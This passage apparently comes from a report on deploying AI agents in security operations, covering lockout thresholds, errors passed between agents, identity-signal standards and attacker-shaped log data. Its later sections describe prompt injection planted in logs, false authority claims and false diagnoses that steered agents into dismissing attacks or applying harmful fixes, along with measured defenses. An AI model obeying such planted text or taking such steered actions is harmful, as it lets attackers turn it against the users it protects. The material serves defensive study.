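| Logistic regression, default | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 | 88,488 |
| Logistic regression, strict | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 | 78,915 |
| Logistic regression, cost-based | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 | 104,266 |
| Random forest, default | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 | 87,570 |
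| Random forest, strict | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 | 65,914 |
| Random forest, cost-based | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 | 90,112 |

With the paper's own costs, the cost-based rule has by far the lowest cost for both classifiers. With the service account's costs, the 9% cutoff's cost becomes the highest and the strict rule's the lowest. A cutoff that works well for opening investigations can therefore work poorly for disabling accounts, even with the same scores.

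Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated analysts as fixed cutoffs and left a study with 40 participants for future work, so the results don't show whether people make better decisions when they see calibrated scores. The cost-based rule also has a safety override that escalates uncertain alerts below its 9% threshold. The override never took effect, because the paper defines high uncertainty as a score between 0.45 and 0.55, which is above that threshold.

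### Acting while evidence is still arriving

So far, p has been a single number, but evidence about an intrusion often arrives over several minutes. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has taken over the marketing account. The SOC then sees a sign-in from Romania, an unfamiliar device and a download of merger files, each ten times as likely with an intruder as without one. Each event multiplies the odds of an intrusion by ten, so the probability rises to 9%, then 50%, then 91%. After the Romanian sign-in alone, the probability is just above the threshold for an ordinary user. For a service account with the same evidence, it would pass the threshold only after the third event.

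This calculation assumes that the events are independent of each other, both when there is an intruder and when there isn't. An employee who travels with a new laptop would produce both of the first two events, so together they should raise the probability by less than two separate factors of ten.

The agent also has to decide when to stop waiting for more evidence, which is known in mathematics as an optimal stopping problem. Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, model a defender who has a limited number of defensive actions, called stops. At each step, the defender either uses one or keeps watching. The defender can't see directly whether an intrusion has begun, but uses observations to update the probability that it has. Ideally, the defender acts at the moment the intrusion starts.

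With l actions left, the defender should use one when

(value of acting now) + V(l − 1) > (value of waiting one step) + V(l),

where V is the expected value of everything that follows, given the number of actions left. The gap between V(l) and V(l − 1) is what the defender gives up by using an action now. It tends to be largest for the last one, so the defender should usually want stronger evidence before using it.

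Hammar and Stadler proved that the best strategies use thresholds, so the defender acts once its belief that an intrusion is under way is high enough. Exact thresholds are too hard to compute for most real networks. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025), which reprints their work, describes an algorithm that estimates the thresholds by adjusting them over many simulated intrusions. They then tested the result on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network. The method outperformed the leading alternatives in their setting. But the thresholds depend on statistics collected on the twin, so they may not suit an attacker whose activity looks different in the logs.

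Being able to wait for more evidence can raise the threshold for acting but never lowers it. A defender who is barely willing to lock an account may do better to wait for one more log entry, if it will arrive soon and the intruder works too slowly to do much in the meantime.

### How fast attackers move

A common measure of that speed is breakout time, the period between an attacker's first access to a network and their move to another system. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders were 65% faster in 2025 than in 2024, with an average breakout time of 29 minutes and a shortest of 27 seconds. In one intrusion, data theft began within four minutes of first access, according to SecurityBrief US's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

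Real damage builds up unevenly. An intruder may spend twenty minutes looking around and then copy everything in two minutes. If damage built up evenly over 29 minutes, a six-minute check would allow about 20 of the 100 units, which is the delay loss in the example above. The 29 minutes also start at first access, before any alert, so detection and triage use up part of the time. CORTEX's median of 152 seconds per alert leaves plenty of time to check a finding in an average intrusion, but very little when theft begins after four minutes.

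Columbus (2026) writes in *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* that AI agents have made breakout time less useful and that CrowdStrike is moving away from it. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organization, security controls blocked an AI agent's first attempt. The agent changed tactics 29 seconds later and went after the domain controller, the server that manages accounts on a Windows network. Seventeen minutes after that, it had taken five password hashes, scrambled forms of passwords that attackers can often crack or reuse. The attacker behind the agent compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organizations.

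This case affects B as well as D. Locking one account prevents less loss if the attacker can switch to another route in half a minute, so a SOC that assumes a lockout ends the attack will set its threshold too low. CrowdStrike found this attacker and three others because all four had left their tools in publicly readable directories, so they may not be typical of more careful attackers.

The strongest evidence of what AI attackers can do comes from a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, described in its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra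 Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Nobody locked an account or revoked a session during the runs, so the test doesn't show how well either response would have worked. It also doesn't show that a check lasting a few minutes is too slow. Six minutes is about 2% of the fastest run, although the total time can't be used to tell how early the model took over its first account.

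The result is more relevant to how many attackers will be able to break into a well-defended network, and therefore to base rates and the size of B. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has already seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though the attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). If more alerts come from real attacks, the same agent's findings become more precise, and more of them will pass a given threshold.

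An attacker's speed does not by itself justify acting on weaker evidence. A faster attacker increases D, which makes checking less attractive, but the threshold for acting immediately does not depend on D. At p = 0.8, disabling the service account has an expected value of −20 however quickly the attacker moves. If the attacker does much of the damage before any response can take effect, B shrinks and the threshold rises. For accounts like this one, fast attackers are a reason to improve the evidence or prepare a milder response, such as the restriction to one server.

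### The dispute over autonomous response

Supporters of autonomous response want defenders to act as fast as attackers. Aubley (2026), in *Autonomous AI Defense*, argues that it is time to take defensive AI "off the leash" so that it can find and fix threats at machine speed. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the NCSC is planning Cyber Shield, a national system in which some agents look for weaknesses and others defend against them "without necessarily needing human intervention".

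The calculations above support this view for ordinary accounts. With the reviewer from the first example, acting immediately is better than checking whenever p is above 11%. Requiring approval for every lockout would usually lose more through delay and wrongly rejected findings than it saved by preventing mistaken lockouts.

But the same agency has also published a case for caution. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers, as reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's program can check whether its exploit worked, while it is often unclear whether a defensive action succeeded. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a mistaken defense, such as a firewall rule that breaks a business function, can cause the disruption it was meant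 to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that organizations should start with low-risk uses, such as summarizing threat intelligence.

Automated defense can look about twice as successful as it is when a test ignores the disruption it causes. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. When only patching counted, the defending agents patched 54.3% of weaknesses, while the attacking agents gained initial access 28.3% of the time. When a patch also had to keep the service available, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9%, and the difference from the attackers was no longer statistically significant.

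The main difficulty in practice is estimating B and C. If a SOC's estimate of C/B could be three times too high or too low, the ordinary user's threshold could be anywhere from 3% to 23%, and the service account's from 63% to 94%. A finding with p = 0.8 clearly justifies locking the ordinary account across that whole range, but it could be above or below the service account's threshold. Rough estimates are therefore good enough for many routine lockouts, but not for the actions that could do the most harm. Under the NCSC's framework, defenders judge automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, which doesn't require a numerical value for each outcome.

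Errors can also arrive in batches. The threshold applies to each finding separately, but one faulty detection rule can flag hundreds of employees at once, for example when the company's VPN provider moves its servers to another country. Suppose an agent wrongly locks out an average of 20 people a day, and the help desk can restore 10 accounts an hour. If the errors are spread evenly over five days, people wait about an hour on average and the company loses 105 working hours. If all 100 errors happen on one morning, people wait about five hours on average and the company loses 505 working hours, assuming the help desk keeps working until it has restored every account.

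Precision over the five days is the same in both cases, but a wrong lockout does about five times as much harm on average in the batch. Raising C from 10 to 50 raises the ordinary user's threshold from 9% to 33%. An agent that looks at one finding at a time cannot detect this change, so it also needs either a count of the other accounts it has just locked or a limit on how many it can lock at once.

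## What happens when one agent relies on another's conclusion

The thresholds for acting assume that the downstream agent knows how likely a finding is to be true. But it has to judge this from the upstream agent's message, which may leave out most of what that agent found. Language models also often adopt another agent's conclusion even when they have enough evidence to reject it.

### What a short message leaves out

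Suppose the upstream agent has finished investigating the marketing employee's sign-in from Romania. The table shows two messages it could send about the same investigation. The details are invented.

| | Bare verdict | Structured finding |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Account compromised | Someone other than the employee may have signed in |
| Uncertainty | Confidence 0.95 | 50%, the share of similar past findings that were right |
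| Raw evidence | None | Log entries for the sign-in, an unfamiliar device and 14 file downloads |
| Failed searches | None listed | The travel list did not respond |
| Other explanations | None listed | A business trip with a new laptop |

The failed search matters most here. Suppose that four in five employees who sign in from abroad are on the travel list, and that intruders only use accounts whose owners are at home. If the search had worked and found no entry, the probability of an intruder would rise from 50% to 83%. Because the search failed, it stays at 50%. A message that reported only "no travel record found" could mean either that the search found no entry or that it failed. A downstream agent that receives the structured finding can try the travel list again or ask the employee, while one that receives only the verdict has no sign that anything is missing.

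The sample request to isolate a machine, described earlier, falls between the two. It includes a pointer to a log entry but no failed searches or alternative explanations.

Tsegai and colleagues built a fuller handoff into AIDA, whose agents share a ledger that they can add to but not edit. One agent runs searches and records the results in the ledger, which the agents that propose, challenge and judge a verdict then use. The judge can order another round of searches if evidence is missing. It corrected 31 wrong verdicts without reversing a correct one.

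An agent can have the complete record and still review verdicts badly. Self-Refine also had its whole investigation available when it reviewed its verdicts, but it corrected only 16 wrong verdicts and made 79 correct ones wrong. Its earlier reasoning was still in the context when it reviewed each case, whereas AIDA's challenger works in a separate context. This suggests that a downstream agent should be able to read the upstream agent's evidence without first reading its argument.

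### When agents copy a wrong answer

A downstream agent can pass on an upstream error, correct it, or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses these three outcomes to estimate how likely each agent in a completed run is to be wrong.

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, measured how much a message changes the downstream answer. They gave language models questions to answer or database queries to write, along with evidence such as text passages or a database's structure. They kept the task and the evidence fixed and varied only the message from an upstream model. The value of the message is

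τ = accuracy with the message − accuracy without it.

An agent that could freely ignore bad messages would never have a negative τ. In all 25 combinations of five downstream models and five benchmarks, τ was positive when the upstream answer was right and negative when it was wrong.

In 2,667 cases, the downstream model could find the correct answer from its own evidence. After seeing the upstream model's message, it answered wrongly in 297 of them (11%). For the worst combination of model and benchmark, the rate was 32%. These rates include cases where the message was correct, so the rate for wrong messages alone should be higher. In 77 of the 82 changed answers that were examined, the downstream model had copied the upstream model's wrong answer exactly.

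Simple precautions did not help. Neither labeling the message as unverified tool output nor telling the model to prioritize its own evidence made a measurable difference. Letting the model answer before it saw the message did not protect its correct answers. A SOC therefore should not expect labeling a finding "unconfirmed" to make a downstream agent skeptical. Removing messages altogether is no solution, because removing correct ones lowered accuracy by 21 to 25 points.

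Copying also weakens the case for acting when two agents agree. In the invented example of 10,000 alerts, the upstream agent reported 585 attacks, of which 90 were real. Suppose a second agent copies the upstream agent's verdict in a fraction c of cases and judges the rest independently, confirming 90% of the real attacks and 5% of the false alarms among them. Overall, it confirms c + 0.9(1 − c) of the real attacks and c + 0.05(1 − c) of the false alarms.

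| Share of verdicts copied | Real attacks confirmed | False findings confirmed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| 10% | 82 | 72 | 53% |
| 30% | 84 | 166 | 34% |

Copying 10% of verdicts nearly triples the number of false findings that pass the check. Even the count in the first row is too low if both agents run on the same model and read the same logs, because they will share some mistakes.

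The arrangement of the agents also matters. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) presents a model that measures how each agent responds to misleading input and combines these responses along the path a message takes. Its predictions depend on where the error enters and which agent's output the system finally uses. If the triage agent in the telecom system mistakes a software upgrade for an attack, the reviewer may receive a detection rule and a containment proposal that agree only because both rely on that mistake.

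A SOC needs each agent's intermediate output to find out where such an error started. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) scores every output for factual errors in chains of agents where each agent receives the original prompt and all earlier outputs. The scores show whether errors grow or shrink from one agent to the next.

### False assurances and false alarms

A wrong finding about an account can be a false alarm or a false assurance that nothing is wrong. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, found that language models check false alarms much more often than false assurances. They studied code instead of accounts, using 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each pairing a function that had a real vulnerability with its repaired version. The models read a function along with notes from a conventional analysis program, then decided whether it was vulnerable. Eleven model configurations from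 four vendors did 16,572 of these audits.

Liu and Gao made some of the notes false. A false assurance claimed that a vulnerable function had a safety check that it lacked. For example, it might cite line 12 as a check for negative numbers when line 12 only returned an error code. A false alarm claimed that a repaired function lacked a check that it had. A model could refute either kind by reading the code. The researchers compared each kind of false note with true notes about the same operations, so the difference in results came from whether the notes were true.

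False assurances lowered the detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. DeepSeek-chat, for example, detected 75% of vulnerabilities when given true notes but 64% when given false assurances. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration, and sometimes raised it. They raised DeepSeek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

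The models' written answers show the same difference. The next table gives the share that disputed a false note. Liu and Gao counted disputes with a keyword rule that misses some, so the true shares are probably higher.

| Model | Disputed false assurances | Disputed false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 28% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-flash, with reasoning | 14% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 7% | 26% |
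| Kimi K3 | 24% | 61% |
| Qwen-plus | 45% | 36% |

When Liu and Gao asked DeepSeek-chat to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. It could refute most of the assurances but usually didn't try to unless asked, which is why a separate verification step helped. The two kinds of claim still differ somewhat in difficulty, because refuting an alarm requires finding a check, while refuting an assurance requires establishing that none exists. DeepSeek-chat's skepticism about alarms also led it to wrongly reject 45% of the true warnings.

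Accuracy alone can hide this effect, because a model that calls almost every function vulnerable has little room to move. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far false notes moved verdicts toward their own claim:

A = [P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)] − [P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)].

When A is positive, false assurances have more influence than false alarms. Liu and Gao fixed this test before running it on seven new models. A averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of the seven models.

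The 19-point drop is the largest in any one configuration. When Liu and Gao pooled several sets of functions, false assurances caused an 8-point drop for both DeepSeek-chat and Qwen-plus, which is a better guide to the typical size of the effect.

### Consequences for lockouts and closed alerts

In a SOC, a finding can be an assurance, such as "the employee is on a business trip", or an alarm, such as "the account is compromised". Liu and Gao tested only code audits, so applying their results to accounts is an inference.

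If the pattern from the code audits carries over, a language model that receives a false report of a compromise will often look for an innocent explanation, which would prevent some wrongful lockouts. But in those audits, the evidence that an alarm was false was always in the function the model was reading. A downstream agent may not have access to evidence such as travel bookings, and a fixed program that disables an account after every high-confidence finding doesn't check for any.

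In the OpenSec simulations, models often acted against harmless targets, which is another reason for doubt. Agents assigned to stop an attack may be less skeptical of alarms than agents that audit code.

Closed alerts are the larger concern. If the upstream agent wrongly reports that the employee is traveling, a downstream agent is likely to accept this and stop investigating. In many systems, no later agent reads a closed alert.

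A rough calculation shows how many attacks a second agent could miss by accepting false assurances when it does review closed alerts. In ALERT-BENCH, Direct-Prompt dismissed 91 of the 225 attacks. Suppose the reviewing agent performed like DeepSeek-chat in the pooled code audits, which detected 61% of vulnerabilities with true notes and 53% with false assurances. It would recover about 56 of the 91 attacks with true notes and 48 with false assurances. The review would still be well worth doing, but the upstream agent's mistaken reasons for closing the alerts would make the reviewer miss about seven more attacks.

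Reassuring statements in a finding therefore need evidence at least as much as alarming ones do. A claim that the employee is traveling should include the booking, and a claim that the device is familiar should include the device's earlier sign-ins.

### When every agent leaves the check to another

A finding can also go unchecked because several agents could examine it and each leaves the checking to the others, which social psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect by giving the same task to single agents and to teams running on the same model.

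One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The single agent wrote the whole program, while in the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. The researchers typically ran each setup about 30 times per model.

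The teams' programs caught fewer cases of sepsis. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the agents built a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

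The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table gives the estimated gain in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points, across all five models. The score is the share of sepsis cases caught in one task and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation in the other.

| Setup | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
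| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Designated safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program, with permission to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy in both tasks. Telling every coder to take responsibility for safety did not reliably close the gap, nor did having coders report concerns to the manager. Having coders review each other's work was also unreliable, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

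Opus 4.1 gave a similar result on a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals. An independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the team's score for ethical conduct above the single agent's.

To find out why the sepsis teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed missed cases and tried to fix them. After they accounted for these three behaviors, the single agent's advantage fell from 24.1 points to 3.9. This supports diffusion of responsibility as the main cause but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed the behaviors and did not assign them. For the news recommender, the same behaviors explained only 16% of the gap, and that result was not statistically significant. All the models came from Anthropic.

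These teams wrote software and proposals, so their results are also indirect evidence about a SOC. The same gap could arise there if a triage agent treats its finding as provisional and expects the response agent to check it, but the response agent treats it as confirmed. This could also happen in the telecom system.

A SOC could make one agent responsible for deciding whether the account is compromised, with access to the original logs and the power to stop the response. Its instructions would have to cover both missing a compromised account and locking out a legitimate user. In the sepsis task, a safer program was one that treated more patients, at a higher cost. Similarly, a SOC agent told only to put safety first might lock more accounts, including those of legitimate users.

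### How identity systems exchange findings

Identity systems already have a standard way to pass such findings between companies. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how one service, the transmitter, notifies another, the receiver, of events that concern a user or device. The OpenID Foundation, which publishes the standard, reports that adopters of the framework and its event types include Apple, IBM and Okta.

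The events come in two sets. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) mainly covers changes that affect a user's current access, such as a revoked session or a new credential. Risk Incident Sharing and Coordination (RISC) covers the account itself, for example when a provider disables it or finds a compromised credential.

Suppose the identity provider concludes that someone has stolen the marketing employee's password, and notifies a file-sharing service where the employee also has an account. It would send a credential-compromise event. Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0*, give a sample with these fields:

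| Field | Sample content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| iss | Address of the identity provider | Identifies the sender |
| jti | A long identification code | Lets the receiver recognize a repeated event |
| iat | 1508184845, or 20:14 UTC on October 16, 2017 | Gives the time at which the sender issued the event |
| aud | Address of the receiving service | Identifies the intended receiver |
| sub_id | A user's account at the identity provider | Identifies the affected account |
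| events | Credential compromise | Gives the type of event |
| credential_type | Password | Identifies the compromised credential |

The sender may add a reason for administrators, a reason for the user, and the time it discovered the compromise. That time can be much later than the theft, so the receiver may not learn how long an intruder has had access. The event has no standard field for confidence, supporting logs, failed searches or other explanations, so it is close to the bare verdict in the first table of this section.

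Even the word "compromised" can mean different things to different senders. In *"Credential compromise" event discussion tomorrow*, a message to the group developing RISC, Bounev (2021) raised the concern that each identity provider has its own criteria. One provider might send the event after finding a password in a leaked database, and another only after someone has used the password. An old leaked password is much weaker evidence of an intruder than an unfamiliar sign-in followed by downloads.

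*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines a risk-level-change event that carries slightly more information. The event rates a user or device as low, medium or high risk and should include a reason. CAEP does not tie these levels to probabilities, so one provider's "high" may mean a 90% chance of compromise and another's may mean 30%.

A transmitter can add its own fields for confidence and evidence. But receivers must ignore fields they don't understand, so they can end up with only the verdict without either side noticing. The two companies need to agree on the extra fields in advance.

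### A valid signature on a false finding

Each event is sent as a Security Event Token, a structured message that the sender can sign. *Security Event Token (SET)* (Hunt, Jones and colleagues, 2018) requires a signature unless something else protects the message from alteration. The receiver checks the signature with the sender's published key. If the signature is valid, the event came from the holder of the matching signing key and nobody changed it on the way. The signature is just as valid if the identity provider's agent mistook a business trip for an intrusion or an attacker misled it.

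Hunt and colleagues describe events as statements of fact from the issuer's perspective, not commands. The receiver decides what, if anything, to do. In the example, the file-sharing service could end the employee's session, ask for another sign-in check or look at its own logs first. The Shared Signals Framework also lets companies agree that certain events trigger mandatory enforcement. In that case, if the identity provider's finding is wrong, the other company locks the employee out without making any further decision.

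Reports of a sender's own actions are easier to trust than its conclusions. An identity provider can confirm that it revoked a session, but it can only infer that an intruder has a password. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026), which sets minimum requirements for compatible products, bases its use cases on session revocations and credential changes, both of which are actions. But a true report can still spread an error. If the identity provider revoked the session because of a false finding, every service that does the same repeats the mistake.

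A receiver can also count the same finding twice. One suspicious sign-in may lead the identity provider to send both a credential-compromise event and a session-revoked event. A downstream agent that treated them as independent evidence would become far too confident. The framework recommends a transaction field, txn, which a transmitter can set to the same value for all events with the same cause. But if the file-sharing service then disables its own account for the employee and reports this to a third company, the rule doesn't require it to reuse the identity provider's value. The third company may then see two separate warnings that both stem from one sign-in.

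Corrections are harder to pass on. RISC includes an event for re-enabling a disabled account, but none for withdrawing a report of a compromised credential. If the identity provider learns that the employee really was in Romania, it can use CAEP to lower the employee's risk level from high to low. Whether the file-sharing service then restores access depends on its own rules.

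## Findings that an attacker has shaped

The agents in the previous section passed on accidental mistakes. An attacker can also cause mistakes deliberately, because the person under investigation writes part of the data the upstream agent reads.

### Who writes a log entry

A sign-in record mixes facts that the identity provider establishes itself with text that it copies from the user's device. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) calls the first provider-derived fields and the second client-supplied fields. The paper studies cloud storage logs, where an attacker can write the file names and the user agent (the text in which a browser or program describes itself). Providers record this text exactly, as investigators need them to, so any agent that reads the log also reads whatever an attacker put there.

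The record of the marketing account's sign-in would contain both kinds of field:

| Field | Where it comes from | What an intruder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Time and result | Identity provider | Choose when to sign in |
| Network address | The connection | Choose a server, and so the apparent country |
| Username | The person signing in | Type any name |
| User agent | The browser or program | Write almost any text |
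| New-device flag | Identity provider, based partly on data from the device | Imitate a familiar device |

Attackers can influence even provider-derived fields. An intruder can't write free text into the network address, but can connect through a server in the employee's home city, which keeps the impossible-travel rule from raising an alert.

An attacker doesn't need an account to write to the logs. A failed sign-in or a request for a missing web page leaves an entry, which often includes the text that caused the error.

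### Staged activity, false metadata and planted text

Attackers can shape a finding by staging activity, falsifying metadata or planting text. Staged activity really happens, but its purpose is to create a misleading record. False metadata misdescribes something real. Addington's examples are a malicious machine named like a backup server and a malicious file whose timestamp an attacker has changed to match a scheduled update. Planted text works by prompt injection, in which a language model treats text in the data as an instruction.

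All three methods can help an attacker get a real attack dismissed or provoke the defender into acting against its own users or machines. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) lists such provocation among the attacker's main goals.

| Method | To have an attack dismissed | To provoke a wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Staged activity | Sign in from the employee's home city during office hours | Enter wrong passwords for an innocent employee |
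| False metadata | Name a malicious machine like a backup server | Put an innocent employee's name on a malicious file |
| Planted text | Add a note that the sign-in is approved | Add a false report that an employee's account is attacking others |

Addington's 50 simulated incidents included ten with planted instructions and five with false logs that implicated the company's own machines. A GPT-4 agent without safeguards took a destructive or incorrect action in 22% of these 15 incidents. It did the same in 14% of incidents that involved only unusual, low-risk activity, so much of the 22% may be ordinary error. Fifteen incidents are too few to measure the difference well.

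### Lockouts as an attack

Attackers were provoking lockouts long before AI agents. MITRE's *CAPEC-2*, an entry in a public catalog of attack methods, explains that many systems lock an account after too many wrong passwords, so an attacker can lock out a user by entering wrong passwords on purpose. MITRE rates the likelihood of this attack as high. Its catalog of software weaknesses has an entry for lockout rules that are too easy to trigger. The longer description, which GCVE's *CWE 645* reproduces, adds that other security events may also trigger a lockout. A finding from an AI agent would be one such event.

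OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, warns in a testing guide that an attacker may try to lock every account in an application. It suggests that a lockout of 5 to 30 minutes may be a good compromise between stopping password guessing and sparing users inconvenience. When a downstream agent disables an account, the account usually stays disabled until an administrator restores it, so an attacker who triggers that response can do more harm.

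Deliberate false alarms also change how strongly an alarm indicates a compromise. Suppose a company has 1,000 accounts, 10 of which are compromised. Bursts of failed sign-ins normally appear on 5 of the compromised accounts and 10 of the others. An account with a burst then has a 33% chance of being compromised, well above the 9% threshold for locking an ordinary user's account.

Suppose an attacker stages bursts against 200 accounts chosen at random. About 212 accounts will show a burst, but only 6 of them will be compromised, so the chance that an account with a burst is compromised falls to about 3%. A program that still relied on the old figure would lock out 206 legitimate users. A help desk that restores ten accounts an hour would need more than 20 hours to let them back in.

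An agent's precision in normal conditions is therefore a poor guide to its precision during such an attack. Signals that anyone can produce from outside, such as failed sign-ins, should count for much less than signals that require control of the account, such as file downloads after a successful sign-in.

### Instructions planted in logs

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how often planted text leads a model to dismiss an attack. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, artificial logs of attacks such as password stuffing and database break-ins. The model's task was to give a verdict, write a summary or recommend a response. Each combination of task, defense and type of planted text was tested on 120 attacks.

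The next table shows how often the planted text succeeded, first with no defense and then with the strongest defense tested. That defense consisted of telling the model that log fields were untrusted and limiting its output to a few fixed answers.

| Planted text | Verdict | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to ignore the task | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False claim to be a SOC administrator | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
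| Imitation of the end of the log, followed by a verdict | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Order disguised as encoded data | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The attacks' average success rate fell from 26.6% to 11.8%. But for verdicts, false claims of authority worked less often (15%) when the researchers only marked the fields as untrusted and did not restrict the model's output. A model limited to fixed answers can still choose one based on a false claim.

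Summaries were the weakest point. In the condition where attacks succeeded 96% of the time, the model left the attack out, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary. It almost never labeled an attack "benign", so a downstream program that looked for that label would have missed nearly all of these failures.

The study covers one older model, and its attackers could not revise their text after seeing the model's response. It also tests only dismissal. Barnes tested the opposite aim on newer models, using planted text meant to steer containment actions. Barnes counted an attempt as successful if the agent's action used a detail, such as a machine name, that appeared only in the planted text. Obvious orders succeeded in 0 to 7% of incidents, and complex or multilingual ones in 0 to 10%. Text that fitted the incident succeeded in 15 to 25%.

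A model that was cautious about acting could still be steered by planted text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took wrong actions in the fewest incidents, but planted text that fitted the incident steered it in 20% of incidents, compared with 15% for Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

A filter can examine log text before the agent reads it. Koutidis and colleagues put 200 hostile prompts into realistic log lines. A small open model recognized 25% of them on its own and 94.5% with a filter that made separate model calls to check for hostile text. The filter wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 harmless lines, but the median time per request rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The prompts came from general collections of harmful requests, so the results are weak evidence about whether the filter would catch a plausible false note about an employee's travel.

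Their system also limits the agent to a closed list of actions, such as blocking an address or disabling a user. Fixed code checks the format of the target and builds the command. Planted text therefore can't become an arbitrary command, but it could still lead the agent to disable an innocent employee's account, because that employee's username is a valid target.

In a live test with 14 alerts about misuse of a valid account, the agent never proposed disabling the account. Four times, it proposed blocking the network address that stood out in the log. If agents tend to act on whatever is most prominent in a log entry, an attacker may be able to choose what an agent acts on by making it prominent.

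### False explanations that agents accept

Planted text can mislead an agent without giving it an order. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) attacked agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. Their attack program sent faulty requests to an application's public pages, which put the attacker's text in the error logs. The text offered a plausible cause for the errors and a harmful fix, such as downgrading a program to a version with a known weakness. The attacker had no access to the system and knew nothing about the agent in advance.

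Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials, covering three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful fixes. The agents adopted the attacker's fix in 90% of trials. GPT-4.1 with the more careful agent design still did so in 82%. The attack succeeded least often on an application where outsiders could write only to records of web addresses, because encoding the addresses garbled the attacker's text.

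Ordinary prompt injection failed completely. The researchers tried ten standard versions three times each in the easiest setting, and in nearly every run the agent recognized the text as malicious or ignored it. The false explanations worked because they seemed to answer the question the agent was investigating. They also consistently got past three existing prompt-injection detectors.

The agents sometimes made the false diagnosis more convincing by adding true details. In one case, an agent looked up the exact version of the web server and cited it as the cause of the errors. A reviewer who checked the version number would have found it correct.

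Pasquini and colleagues expect the attack to carry over to AI agents in SOCs, but they did not test it there. An attacker might put comparable text in sign-in logs to make a burst of failed sign-ins look like the result of an outdated phone app.

Their defense, AIOpsShield, removes the attacker's text before the agent reads it. Before deployment, it sends a unique marker through every input it can find, searches the logs for the marker, and builds templates for the entries that contain it. During operation, it replaces text from outside users with placeholders such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see when a name or address recurs.

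None of the attacks worked when the researchers repeated them with AIOpsShield in place, and the agents' normal performance did not decline. The defense can still miss inputs that the initial search did not find and log entries without a regular structure.

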